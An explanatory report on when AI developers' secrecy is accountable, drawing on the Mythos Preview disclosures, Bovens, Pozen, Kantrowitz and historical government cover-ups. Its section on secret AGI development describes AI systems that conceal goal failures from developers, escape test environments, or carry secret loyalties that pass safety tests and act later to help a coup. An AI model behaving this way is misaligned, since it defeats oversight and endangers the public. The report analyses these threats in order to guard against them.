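# Legitimate confidentiality and unaccountable secrecy in AI development

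## What AI developers keep secret, and why

AI developers and governments hold a great deal of information about advanced AI systems that the public never sees, including how the systems work, which dangerous tasks they can perform, how they have failed, and which of them a company runs only for its own staff. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of this information. They withhold it to keep it from thieves, attackers and competitors, but withholding it can also hide danger, misconduct or error. Confidentiality here means withholding information from the public while an independent party can see it, test the reason for withholding it, and act on what it finds. Unaccountable secrecy means withholding information when nobody except those who benefit from the secrecy can check the reason or act on the hidden facts.

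There is no agreed line between frontier developers and other AI companies. In its 2025 policy proposal *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, suggested thresholds for disclosure rules of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

### The case of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusual skill at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser. One benchmark used flaws that Mozilla had since fixed in its Firefox browser. Mythos Preview turned these flaws into a working attack 181 times, compared with twice in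 several hundred attempts for an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

Such a claim matters to anyone who depends on a computer, but Anthropic could publish almost none of the evidence for it. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and attackers could have used the details to exploit them. Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on the company's word about its own product. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes for various findings. A hash is a short string that a mathematical function computes from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string, but any later change to the document would produce a different string. They promised to release the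 underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software.

A hash proves that a document existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the flaw is serious or show whether the company left other findings off the list. Tests by outsiders provide some of the missing evidence. In a later update, Anthropic cited XBOW, a security company that found the model a large step up on XBOW's own benchmark, and two academic benchmarks on which the model came first. Such results give evidence of the model's capability without exposing unpatched flaws, although Anthropic chose which ones to cite.

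The danger has also lasted longer than the deadline might suggest. Anthropic (2026) states on its public disclosure dashboard that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them, about one in eight. The 135 days start when a vulnerability is reported, so a finding not yet reported has no deadline. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had been sent to the software's maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without that independent check. The company gives limited capacity as one reason for the delay, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to test.

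### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens included them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. The forum need not impose the sanction itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but can expose its conduct to a parliament that has the power to do so.

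On this definition, transparency is not the same as accountability. A company can publish hundreds of pages and still answer to nobody, because publication does not by itself oblige any specific body to examine the material. Legitimate confidentiality is possible because a forum can question and judge an actor on evidence that the public does not see. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, where he counted open government as an important prerequisite for accountability, so some care is needed in applying his scheme to private companies.

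For secrecy to be accountable, people would need to know that something is being withheld, and an independent party would need to see all of it. The secrecy would also need a specific reason, a time limit and a consequence. The Mythos Preview disclosures meet this definition only in part. Each maintainer receives a full report on its own software and can dispute it. The security firms see the findings they review, but Anthropic hired them. The public sees totals and hashes. The disclosure process does not give any of these parties both the full record and the power to impose consequences.

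### The security case for secrecy

The first argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent theft. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion and notes that US export controls aim to keep the hardware needed for one from rival states. For such a state, stealing a finished American model could be far more attractive than training one. The paper cites a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that runs from level 1, enough to deter hobbyists, to level 5, enough to stop the most capable attackers in the world. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2.

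Delaney and Acharya list several security lapses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the developer xAI. None of these incidents involved a state stealing weights, but they show that the defences were weak, and it seems safe to infer that a well-funded intelligence service could do worse. Sabotage is also a worry, because someone who can tamper with a model in development may also corrupt the later models that it helps to train.

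Information can do harm even if no one steals it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The hazard may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as the knowledge that a fission bomb works, which shows other countries that the effort can succeed. Drawing attention to information can also be hazardous. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to consider, and a published warning about the most promising one shortens the search, even if every fact in it was already public. This applies directly to AI testing, because a developer that announces which dangerous tasks its model does well also shows people who want to misuse it where to look.

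Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious such harms are. His catalogue also includes the risks that a competitor grows stronger or that another firm obtains one's intellectual property. Because "information hazard" can cover both instructions for causing a plague and a loss of market share, a developer that uses the term still has to explain who would be harmed.

Publication also helps defenders, so its net effect depends on which side gains more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined the factors that decide this, including whether adequate defensive measures are possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge independently. AI researchers had borrowed much of their thinking from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours the defence because the software's maker can send every user a patch. Shevlane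 and Dafoe argued that researchers cannot assume the same for AI. If a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, defenders cannot patch the human body, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Their tentative conclusion removes a presumption in favour of publishing but does not replace it with a presumption of secrecy.

Bostrom also cautioned that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to its value, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. The people best placed to judge whether a secret is dangerous also tend to benefit from keeping it.

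### The withheld items, one by one

The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. States, criminals and rival companies could all use them, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The danger fades only when equally capable models become available to anyone. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep weights secret, since the weights are the product. Some developers deliberately publish theirs, and the strength of the case for secrecy depends on what the model can do.

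Algorithmic secrets are unpublished designs and training methods that make a model more capable or cheaper. The law can protect them as trade secrets if they have commercial value because they are secret and their owner takes reasonable steps to guard them. The most valuable ones can be exploited only by organisations with a great deal of computing power, meaning competitors and states. They may not stay secret for long, because employees change jobs and other laboratories make the same discoveries. The commercial motive for secrecy is so strong that an outsider can hardly tell whether there is also a security motive. Motives for withholding training data are similarly hard to judge. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, noted that companies call their datasets commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness would reveal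 copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits.

It helps to separate the findings of dangerous-capability tests from the methods. The public has reason to know that a model can help a novice with a certain attack, and disclosing that finding carries at most an attention hazard. The prompts and the model's answers, however, may amount to the attack itself. The danger lasts until users install patches if the attack targets software, and may last for decades if it is biological. Developers also have commercial reasons both to withhold and to publish results, since an alarming result can delay a product or invite regulation, while an impressive one advertises it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post its author describes as speculative, relays an April 2025 *Financial Times* report in which former Google DeepMind researchers described growing caution there about papers that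 might help competitors or show the company's Gemini models in a poor light. Of these two concerns, only the one about helping competitors could overlap with security.

The reason for keeping unpatched vulnerabilities secret is specific and temporary, but it lasts beyond the release of a patch. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also turn known flaws into working attacks, so a published fix helps attackers target users who have not yet installed it. The developer has little commercial reason to hide a flaw in other people's software, but it may have one when the flaw is in its own systems.

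Details of safeguards include the filters that block dangerous requests, the rules that trigger an alert, and the methods that have defeated both. People who want to misuse the model could exploit these details until the developer changes the safeguard. The forum post accepts this reason for withholding successful attacks on released models, but also suggests less defensible reasons for secrecy. A company might keep a safety technique to itself to be "the only safe lab", or hide a technique that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. The post presents these as possible incentives, with only anecdotal evidence that anyone acts on them.

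Personal data differs from everything else on the list because the people at risk are users and bystanders. Fraudsters, blackmailers and governments could exploit it, and the danger may grow as the data ages. Bostrom imagined a future dictator going through emails and search queries that citizens wrote unguardedly before he came to power. Companies have commercial reasons both to protect their customers' data and to collect more of it. They can also use privacy as an excuse to refuse researchers' requests for data, although researchers could answer many of their questions with aggregate figures alone.

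Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. In August 2025 Delaney and Acharya pointed to an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and that the company did not plan to release for months. Knowing that such a model exists and where it runs would help a thief. The danger from theft is highest while the model is ahead of anything on the market, which is also when exclusive use is worth most to the developer, especially if the model speeds up the company's own research. Delaying release also benefits the public by giving selected defenders time to prepare, although outsiders can prepare only for models they know about. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could prepare.

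Developers have a security reason to keep incidents (break-ins, accidents and harmful behaviour by models) secret until they have fixed the vulnerability, because attackers could reuse the details. After that the security reason largely lapses, but the commercial reason remains because disclosure could still bring embarrassment and legal trouble. The forum post compares this with the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in 2025 about their reluctance to share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge, and one described data as "the new gold". On that view, a company benefits more from keeping a crash report private, even if publishing it would help every manufacturer avoid the same accident.

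### Who could safely see what

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share what they could not publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield applied this test to information that exists before a training run begins. On security, for example, a company could tell the public whether it considers its protections sufficient, and tell the government which RAND level it has reached and by what measures. He saw little commercial objection to naming the external evaluators in advance, because companies already publish that information after training. He also did not think the paperwork would be a serious burden, because the companies already hold all the information.

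Belfield also gave a reason for sharing together the length of a training run, the computing power, the size of the dataset and the expected capability. These should be roughly proportional to one another, so a government that has all four can notice when one does not fit. On the commercially sensitive items, he says little more than that costs and benefits need weighing. This leaves the hard question unresolved, because under the commitments the company does the weighing.

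The table extends Belfield's division from two audiences to four, and from training plans to the items above. The placements of those items are judgements drawn from the reasons already given, not Belfield's own.

| Item | Who could exploit disclosure | How long the danger lasts | Does commercial interest also favour secrecy? | Audience that could safely see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States, criminals, rivals | Until equally capable models are freely available | Yes, strongly | Auditor and regulator, by testing the model under tight security; no one needs to take a copy away |
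| Algorithmic secrets | Rivals and states with large computing resources | Until others make the same discovery | Yes, strongly | Auditor and regulator, where a safety claim depends on the method |
| Dangerous-capability results | People planning an attack | Until a defence is in place; possibly decades in biology | Mixed | Public: the finding. Vetted researchers: the test method. Auditor and regulator: the full results |
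| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Criminals, states | Until users install the patch | Little for other people's software; strongly for the developer's own | The software's maintainer at once; auditor and regulator: the full list, under tight security; public: totals now, details after the patch |
| Safeguard details | People trying to misuse the model | Until the developer changes the safeguard | Mixed | Public: purpose and measured success rate. Vetted researchers, auditor and regulator: the workings |
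| Personal data | Fraudsters, blackmailers, governments | A lifetime or longer | Mixed | Public and researchers: aggregate figures. Auditor and regulator: only the records that a specific question requires |
| Internal deployments | Thieves, saboteurs, rivals | While the model is ahead of public ones | Yes, strongly | Public: existence and a summary of risks. Auditor and regulator: capabilities, uses and controls |
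| Incidents | Attackers who could repeat the method | Until the repair | Yes, and for long after the repair | Regulator and auditor at once; vetted researchers and the public after the repair |

The danger of disclosing information and a company's commercial interest in withholding it can end at different times, and when they do, the timing of disclosure helps show why the company kept the secret. If a company withheld its account of an incident because disclosure was dangerous before the repair, it needs another reason to keep withholding it a year afterward.

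### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long distrusted security that depends on a secret design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that the system must not require secrecy and could be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble. All the protection should lie in the key, a small secret value that users can change, because designs leak through captured equipment, defectors and patient study, and a key is quicker to replace than a whole system. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version of the principle, "The enemy knows the system." Designers who follow it assume that the opponent already has the design, though they don't have to publish it.

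Among the items in the table, the principle applies most directly to safeguard details and to the measures that protect a developer's computers. Anyone can probe a public model thousands of times to learn what its filters let through, so keeping the filters secret can at best delay attackers. A developer may still have good reason not to publish how they work. But a safeguard that would fail once outsiders understood it is weak, so if a developer gives that as its reason for secrecy, an auditor should examine that safeguard first. The principle also applies to the part of an incident report that explains how a defence failed, once the developer has repaired it. It applies to internal deployments only in that a hidden model's safety should not depend on nobody knowing the model exists.

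Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to unpatched vulnerabilities. Kerckhoffs would consider software already insecure if it fails as soon as someone learns of a flaw. That is a reason to fix the flaw quickly, but not to publish it before it is fixed. The principle does not apply to algorithmic secrets, because their secrecy protects a commercial or national lead and no defence depends on it. Nor does it apply to personal data or the harmful details in capability results, because the information itself needs protecting. Weights are the closest equivalent to the key in Kerckhoffs's scheme, the one thing that must stay secret when the opponent knows everything else. But he was willing to rely on a key because its owner could change it if it was stolen, and a developer cannot change the copy of a model that a thief already has.

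## When secrecy stops being accountable

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company weighs the public benefit of disclosure against the harm to its own business. Governments make similar judgements about military and intelligence secrets, and most of the writing on when outsiders should accept such judgements is about governments. In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defined secrecy as intentional concealment. She treated it as neither good nor bad in itself, because people need some of it to protect their privacy, plans and property. But she also linked it to power, since anyone who controls what other people know influences what they choose to do. She therefore left individuals broad control over their personal secrets and expected those who combine secrecy with power over others to justify it. On her view, an employee may keep their medical history confidential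 without explaining why, but a company that keeps evidence of its model's dangers confidential owes outsiders an explanation.

### Secrets that outsiders know about

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) described a conflict within democracy. Citizens cannot hold officials to account without information, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in public. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) attributes two justifications for secrecy to Thompson. One is necessity. The other is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", which means that the public knows about the decision to keep certain facts secret and can debate it without learning the facts themselves. For example, a parliament can openly debate whether the police may use undercover agents, without naming any of them.

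Necessity is a weak justification when only the people who claim it can test it. The Blog of the APA (2026) gives the example of Polish leaders who saw their alliance with the United States as protection against Russia and judged it necessary for security to assist a secret American programme for transferring prisoners. They may have sincerely believed this, but citizens who had never heard of the programme could not ask whether it was true.

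In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguished shallow secrets, which people know exist, from deep secrets, whose existence is itself hidden. He took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows an agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if nobody outside has any idea that the agency has such evidence. People who know of a shallow secret can demand its release or challenge the officials who keep it. In AI development, Anthropic's list of unpatched vulnerabilities is a shallow secret, since the company publishes the totals. A powerful model that a company runs internally without announcing it would be a deep secret.

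Pozen treated a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. In his example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, telling a few Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome more than telling many more intelligence officers, because the lawyers' main duty is to enforce the law. By the same reasoning, telling two people whose careers do not depend on the product about a worrying test result may do more good than telling another hundred engineers. Timing matters because people who learn of a decision after officials have carried it out can no longer influence it.

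How much people know is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the secret. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. Pozen suggested asking whether the public had meaningful notice, but offered no general solution. An AI company could say that everyone knows it tests its models, but that knowledge doesn't give the public notice that a model has broken out of its test environment.

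Pozen accepted that deep secrecy can sometimes be useful. Health officials who discover a new virus may say nothing for a while to avoid a panic that later proves unwarranted. But this defence assumes that the officials should decide whether the public gets the chance to take precautions. The more common defences of secrecy do not require anyone to hide that a secret exists. For example, the justices of the US Supreme Court can speak freely in their private conferences even though everyone knows the conferences take place. Deep secrecy may also cause leaks, because an official who objects has few people to turn to. Pozen thought this might explain why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told *The New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme.

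Secrecy can be unaccountable even when the public knows that the secret exists. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon has pointed out that these shallow secrets can also conceal illegal government conduct. The public may know that a file exists, and may even have approved the rule that keeps it closed, although no one independent has opened it.

### Errors that powerful people want to keep

Secrecy can also harm the people who keep the secret. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a country gains more from open technical research than its adversaries do. Following Karl Popper, he described scientific progress as trial and the elimination of error. A "cherished error" is one that powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack such errors at meetings and in journals,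 but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political contest that the stronger side wins even if it is wrong.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy spreads corruption. A 1982 order by President Reagan forbade officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read this list as a summary of what people use secrecy for. He thought more officials would abuse secrecy as they saw colleagues do so without being punished. Corruption takes time to spread this way, so a new organisation set up in an emergency can work well in secret for a while. He thought the scientific organisations created at the start of the Second World War had benefited from this delay, and that secrecy owed part of its good reputation to such short-term successes.

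The essay contains few examples, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him are strongly biased towards openness. His best evidence comes from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), objected to open research on codes because a handful of mathematicians might show other countries that those countries' codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that Inman was assuming the countries' own secret agencies would miss what a small group working openly could find. If so, the NSA might be missing things too.

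Companies develop many successful products in secret, which is a possible objection to Kantrowitz, but customers find the faults in those products once they go on sale. A model used only internally has no customers. Kantrowitz was also writing about the pace of military technology rather than safety, but his account of cherished errors still fits AI safety well, because a company may lose a lot of money by admitting that its most valuable model is unsafe.

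### The five conditions

Together these arguments support five conditions for accountable secrecy. The list is this report's own synthesis.

1. There is a specific reason for the secrecy, tied to a specific harm that disclosure would cause.
2. Outsiders know that the developer or agency is withholding something of this kind.
3. An independent party sees the whole record and chooses what to look at.
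4. The secrecy ends, or someone reviews it, by a set date.
5. The independent party can publish its findings, take them to a higher authority or impose a sanction.

The first condition narrows Thompson's test of necessity. An expert can check a claim that a particular transcript would teach a novice how to make a weapon, but nobody can check a category such as "commercial sensitivity" or "national security". The second condition comes from Thompson and Pozen, and the words "of this kind" require more informative notice than a general statement that the company has secrets.

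The third condition follows from Pozen's point about the sorts of people who know a secret and Kantrowitz's point about cherished errors. If the people who want to keep an error also select the evidence, the reviewer is unlikely to find it. The reviewer must be free to open any document, even without reading them all. Timing also matters, because a reviewer who first sees a model after the company has used it internally for six months cannot affect the decision to use it.

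Jeremy Bentham supplied the reasoning behind a time limit. According to Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), Bentham held that publicity about a secret eventually stops doing harm but never stops doing good. He conceded that in defence and foreign relations nobody could say in advance when that time would come, which is why the fourth condition allows a review instead of automatic release. A deadline can also affect conduct before it arrives. David Luban, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that officials who expect publicity are more likely to adopt policies that could withstand it.

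The fifth condition is Bovens's requirement of a consequence. Pozen describes how the George W. Bush administration often limited its most sensitive briefings to eight congressional leaders and tried to stop them from sharing what they heard with colleagues or staff. The briefings created a historical record but led to little resistance at the time. The leaders received some of the information but could do very little with it.

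### Two examples

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through every step of making a dangerous pathogen, and it withholds the transcripts. Its reason is specific, since anyone who read the transcripts could follow the steps. To meet the second condition, the company announces that the model gave serious help in a biological test and that it is withholding the details. This carries some risk. Sagar objects to such rules because giving reasons for a secret can undermine it, while reasons vague enough to be safe may tell the public very little. Here the company can tell the public the category of danger and name the pathogen only to the reviewer.

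The reviewer might be a government laboratory whose cleared biologists would rerun the test and could open any transcript, including those from tests omitted from the company's summary. Since the danger could last for decades, setting a fixed date to release the recipe would be reckless, but the laboratory could review the decision every two years. It would also need the power to state publicly that the company had understated the result, or to refer the matter to an authority that could delay the model's release. The secrecy would then meet all five conditions even if the public never saw the recipe. It would fail the third condition if the company instead chose ten transcripts for the laboratory to read.

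Suppose the developer withholds the number of safety incidents it recorded last year. That number alone would not help anyone build a weapon. The best security argument for withholding it resembles one that William Colby, a former head of the CIA, made to Congress about the total US intelligence budget. Sagar quotes his warning that publishing a single figure would lead people to ask why it had gone up or down, and that the answers would soon reveal the agency's activities. An intruder might similarly infer from a sudden rise in incidents that the company had noticed a break-in. This could justify delaying publication by some months or using annual totals, but not permanent secrecy. Congress required publication of the total intelligence budget in 2007.

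A company might also object that the count would mislead people, because a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. That is a reason to publish the definition of an incident and the amount of testing along with the count. The objection does not identify any harm from disclosure, so it fails the first condition. The second condition also fails if the company has never said that it keeps a count, because outsiders then cannot tell whether it is hiding a large number or has no count. An independent party would need to see the underlying log as well as the total, because staff can lower the count by recording incidents as routine faults. That party should itself be able to publish the count after any short delay. The company can justify keeping the recipe secret much more easily, even though the recipe is far more dangerous than the count.

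### How accountable secrecy decays

A company can meet all five conditions on paper and still move towards unaccountable secrecy without deciding to deceive anyone. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), Ezell and Bucknall drew on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four practices that can obstruct risk management. They wrote that AI developers may have incentives to behave in the same way, a weaker claim than saying that they do.

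Secrecy is hardest for an auditor to detect when a company avoids producing unwelcome evidence. A developer that expects an awkward answer can skip a test or run it with so little effort that the model appears harmless. An auditor may then read every file in the company without finding the danger. Access to the whole record is therefore not enough if the developer alone decides what goes into it. The auditor must also be able to ask which tests are missing, and ideally to run them.

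Ezell and Bucknall also considered who can see information inside a company as well as outside it. A security team may have good reason to limit a report on stolen credentials to six people. If the company later applies the same restriction to reports of dangerous model behaviour, its own safety staff may not learn of them, and then an auditor who interviews those staff won't either. Because each new restriction can look like sensible security, people may not notice that the original reason no longer applies.

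A company can also influence how credible the evidence seems. It might call its own favourable test rigorous and an outsider's unfavourable one preliminary, while withholding the data needed to compare them. Officials do something similar when they say that others would agree with them if they knew what insiders know. *Security Classification of Information* warns that this habit can damage a government's credibility. Finally, a company can avoid acknowledging a risk. If it never defines a dangerous level of capability, it never has to report that a model has reached it. Outsiders then know of no secret, and the company can truthfully say that its records contain no finding of danger.

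Ezell and Bucknall's remedies include outside risk assessments, protection for people who report risks, limits on confidentiality, and required experiments. Requiring experiments would address missing tests, which a disclosure rule cannot do. Another of their options, expanding legal privileges, seems to conflict with the others because it would give companies more protection for some information. It could be justified if fear of lawsuits discourages companies from studying their own risks. But a privilege that also kept the results from a regulator would remove the independent oversight that makes confidentiality legitimate.

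### Developing highly capable AI in secret

These weaknesses would matter most if a company hid the existence of its most capable system. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against doing so in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He estimated that developers typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep the system secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown, and to use it in the meantime to speed up their own research.

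In that situation, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which warnings to act on. Developers can notice and repair some failures in a system's goals, but other failures would lead the system to keep them from noticing. If the system was more capable than its developers and had wide access to their computers, a single concealed failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system with the wrong goals that the people in charge believed to be safe, partly because they had strong motives to believe it. That belief would be a cherished error in Kantrowitz's sense, and few people would be in a position to correct it.

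Kokotajlo also explained why telling the government might not help. A company that did not tell the president about a project would risk a shutdown if an employee exposed it. If the company had already persuaded the president that the work was vital to national security, he might regard the employee as a traitor. A government that also benefits from a secret does not count as an independent party under the third condition.

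Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would probably learn of an American project by spying. He noted that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposed that companies publish their internal models' capabilities and their reasons for believing the models are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models, while keeping the weights secret.

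Kokotajlo accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner under his proposal, and he was not confident in the details. One objection is that 10,000 accounts would give thieves and saboteurs many more ways in, even with monitoring. His earlier view may also have been right, since a rival that suspects a breakthrough may invest less than one that sees it on a public leaderboard. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), judged that more openness looked mostly beneficial in the short term but its later strategic effects were complex. The prediction of long secrecy is also uncertain, because developers need customers and investors. Kokotajlo agreed that a system that learned from millions of customer interactions would be hard to hide.

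These objections are stronger against mass access than against announcing what a model can do. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed that a developer can announce a dangerous capability while limiting who may use it, but the company chose to do this, and no rule obliges it to do so again.

Kokotajlo also worried about what a small group might do with a system that worked as intended. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) developed this concern. People who wanted to seize power have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems could replace many of them. The paper described systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that pass safety tests and act later, and a few people with exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as cyberattack and strategy. Secrecy makes the last two possible, because outsiders cannot check a model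 for hidden loyalties without access to it, or prepare for abilities they have not heard of. The paper's proposed remedies include auditing for secret loyalties and sharing advanced systems among several parties.

A sceptic can answer that the group would need a long lead over every rival and would have to turn an advantage in software into control of armies and ministries, where many people would notice. A head of state who already commands loyal AI systems might also act openly, and transparency alone would not stop him. Sharing abilities more widely is also dangerous if they include cyberattack. These objections are reasons to doubt how likely a coup is, but they do not weaken the case for letting several institutions with different interests inspect a model for hidden loyalties, because the inspectors would not need to use its dangerous abilities.

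### Overseers who cannot speak

Every proposal to let a trusted party see what the public cannot faces a difficulty that Sagar raised in 2007. In an ordinary legislature, one honest member who discovers a conspiracy can warn the public. A committee that oversees secrets cannot allow this, because any member could then disclose anything, so it has to decide by a rule such as majority vote. The majority may then help hide the government's misconduct if it supports the government, or disclose secrets for political advantage if it opposes it. Even if the committee does its work perfectly, citizens lack the information that would give them good reason to trust it. Sagar returned to the dilemma of state secrecy in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013).

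Oversight also has practical problems, because the officials under scrutiny often control what the overseers see. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned of a warrantless wiretapping programme from the news, and one of them, Ron Wyden, remarked, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Sagar thought such failures could be repaired, at least in theory. He saw the lack of grounds for trust as a deeper problem, and concluded that democracies in practice rely on leaks, and therefore on the press and the conscience of individuals. In a later reply to Pozen, Sagar (2013) argued that legal, technological and political constraints prevent the executive from stopping leaks. Pozen considered leaks too unreliable, partial and late to replace proper rules of disclosure.

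One reply to Sagar is that the public can judge an overseer without seeing the secret. It can know who appoints and pays the overseer, whether the overseer may demand any record, and how often a company has refused. Two overseers with opposed interests are less likely than one to collude with the company. An overseer could publish a hash of its confidential findings when it makes them, as Anthropic did for its vulnerabilities, so that the public could later check whether it had raised the alarm in time. Sagar was writing about state intelligence, where the executive decides how much harm a disclosure would do. For a company's secrets, the law can let someone other than the company decide, but this advantage disappears if the government wants the secret kept as much as the company does.

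These measures give the public reason to trust the arrangement but cannot show that it worked in a particular case. The US court that reviews secret surveillance requests approves almost all of them, and critics call it a rubber stamp. Pozen answered that the court often makes officials change a request before approving it, and that officials prepare requests more carefully because they expect a review. The published approval rate is consistent with both accounts. An AI auditor that reports no serious problems may likewise have found none or failed to look, and outsiders may be unable to tell which until the secrecy ends. That could take decades for a biological result, and until then they can judge the auditor only by its record on other secrets that have become public.

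## Government secrecy that hid abuse

Official inquiries and courts later examined how well overseers had performed in some cases of government secrecy. Four American cases are well documented: the radiation experiments of the 1940s, a lawsuit over a military air crash, the intelligence programmes that the Senate investigated in 1975, and the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. Each involved something the government had good reason to keep secret.

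### The plutonium injections

From 1945 to 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium. They wanted to learn how the body absorbs and excretes these metals so that the project could protect the workers who handled them. The security reason for secrecy was the bomb. The *ACHRE Report* (1995), by a presidential inquiry called the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, accepted that national security may have required doctors to hide the names of classified substances, but not that it required them to experiment on patients without their knowledge. The patients, except possibly the polonium group, were probably never told that the injections could not help them.

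The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the project's work on 1 January 1947. A few weeks earlier Hymer Friedell, one of the project's senior doctors, had recommended releasing a report on two of the plutonium patients, because the existing rules allowed it. An AEC declassification officer disagreed. According to *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the Advisory Committee's 1995 report, the officer warned that the paper's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public and that, without documents proving consent, the government might face "a devastating lawsuit". On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC gave a general instruction for the same two reasons, neither of which concerned a foreign enemy. His memorandum, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), told officials to withhold any document on human experiments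 that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify it as secret.

The AEC was mainly hiding the lack of consent. In 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote two letters requiring that future experiments offer the patient some hope of benefit and that doctors record the patient's consent. The AEC then applied the same requirements when deciding which old experiments it could declassify. The plutonium injections had not met these requirements, so they had to stay secret. Few researchers saw the requirements. The Advisory Committee noted that AEC officials publicly said secrecy should be limited to national security, but privately cited public relations and legal liability as reasons for secrecy.

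Many people knew about the plutonium injections. Public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. Some insiders pressed for openness. In July 1947 Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, reported that the directors of its biology and health divisions saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the reports. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still refused, saying the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. A fuller 1950 report became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. When AEC officials arranged follow-up studies in 1973, they withheld the purpose from two surviving patients and told relatives of dead patients that the studies concerned past medical treatment.

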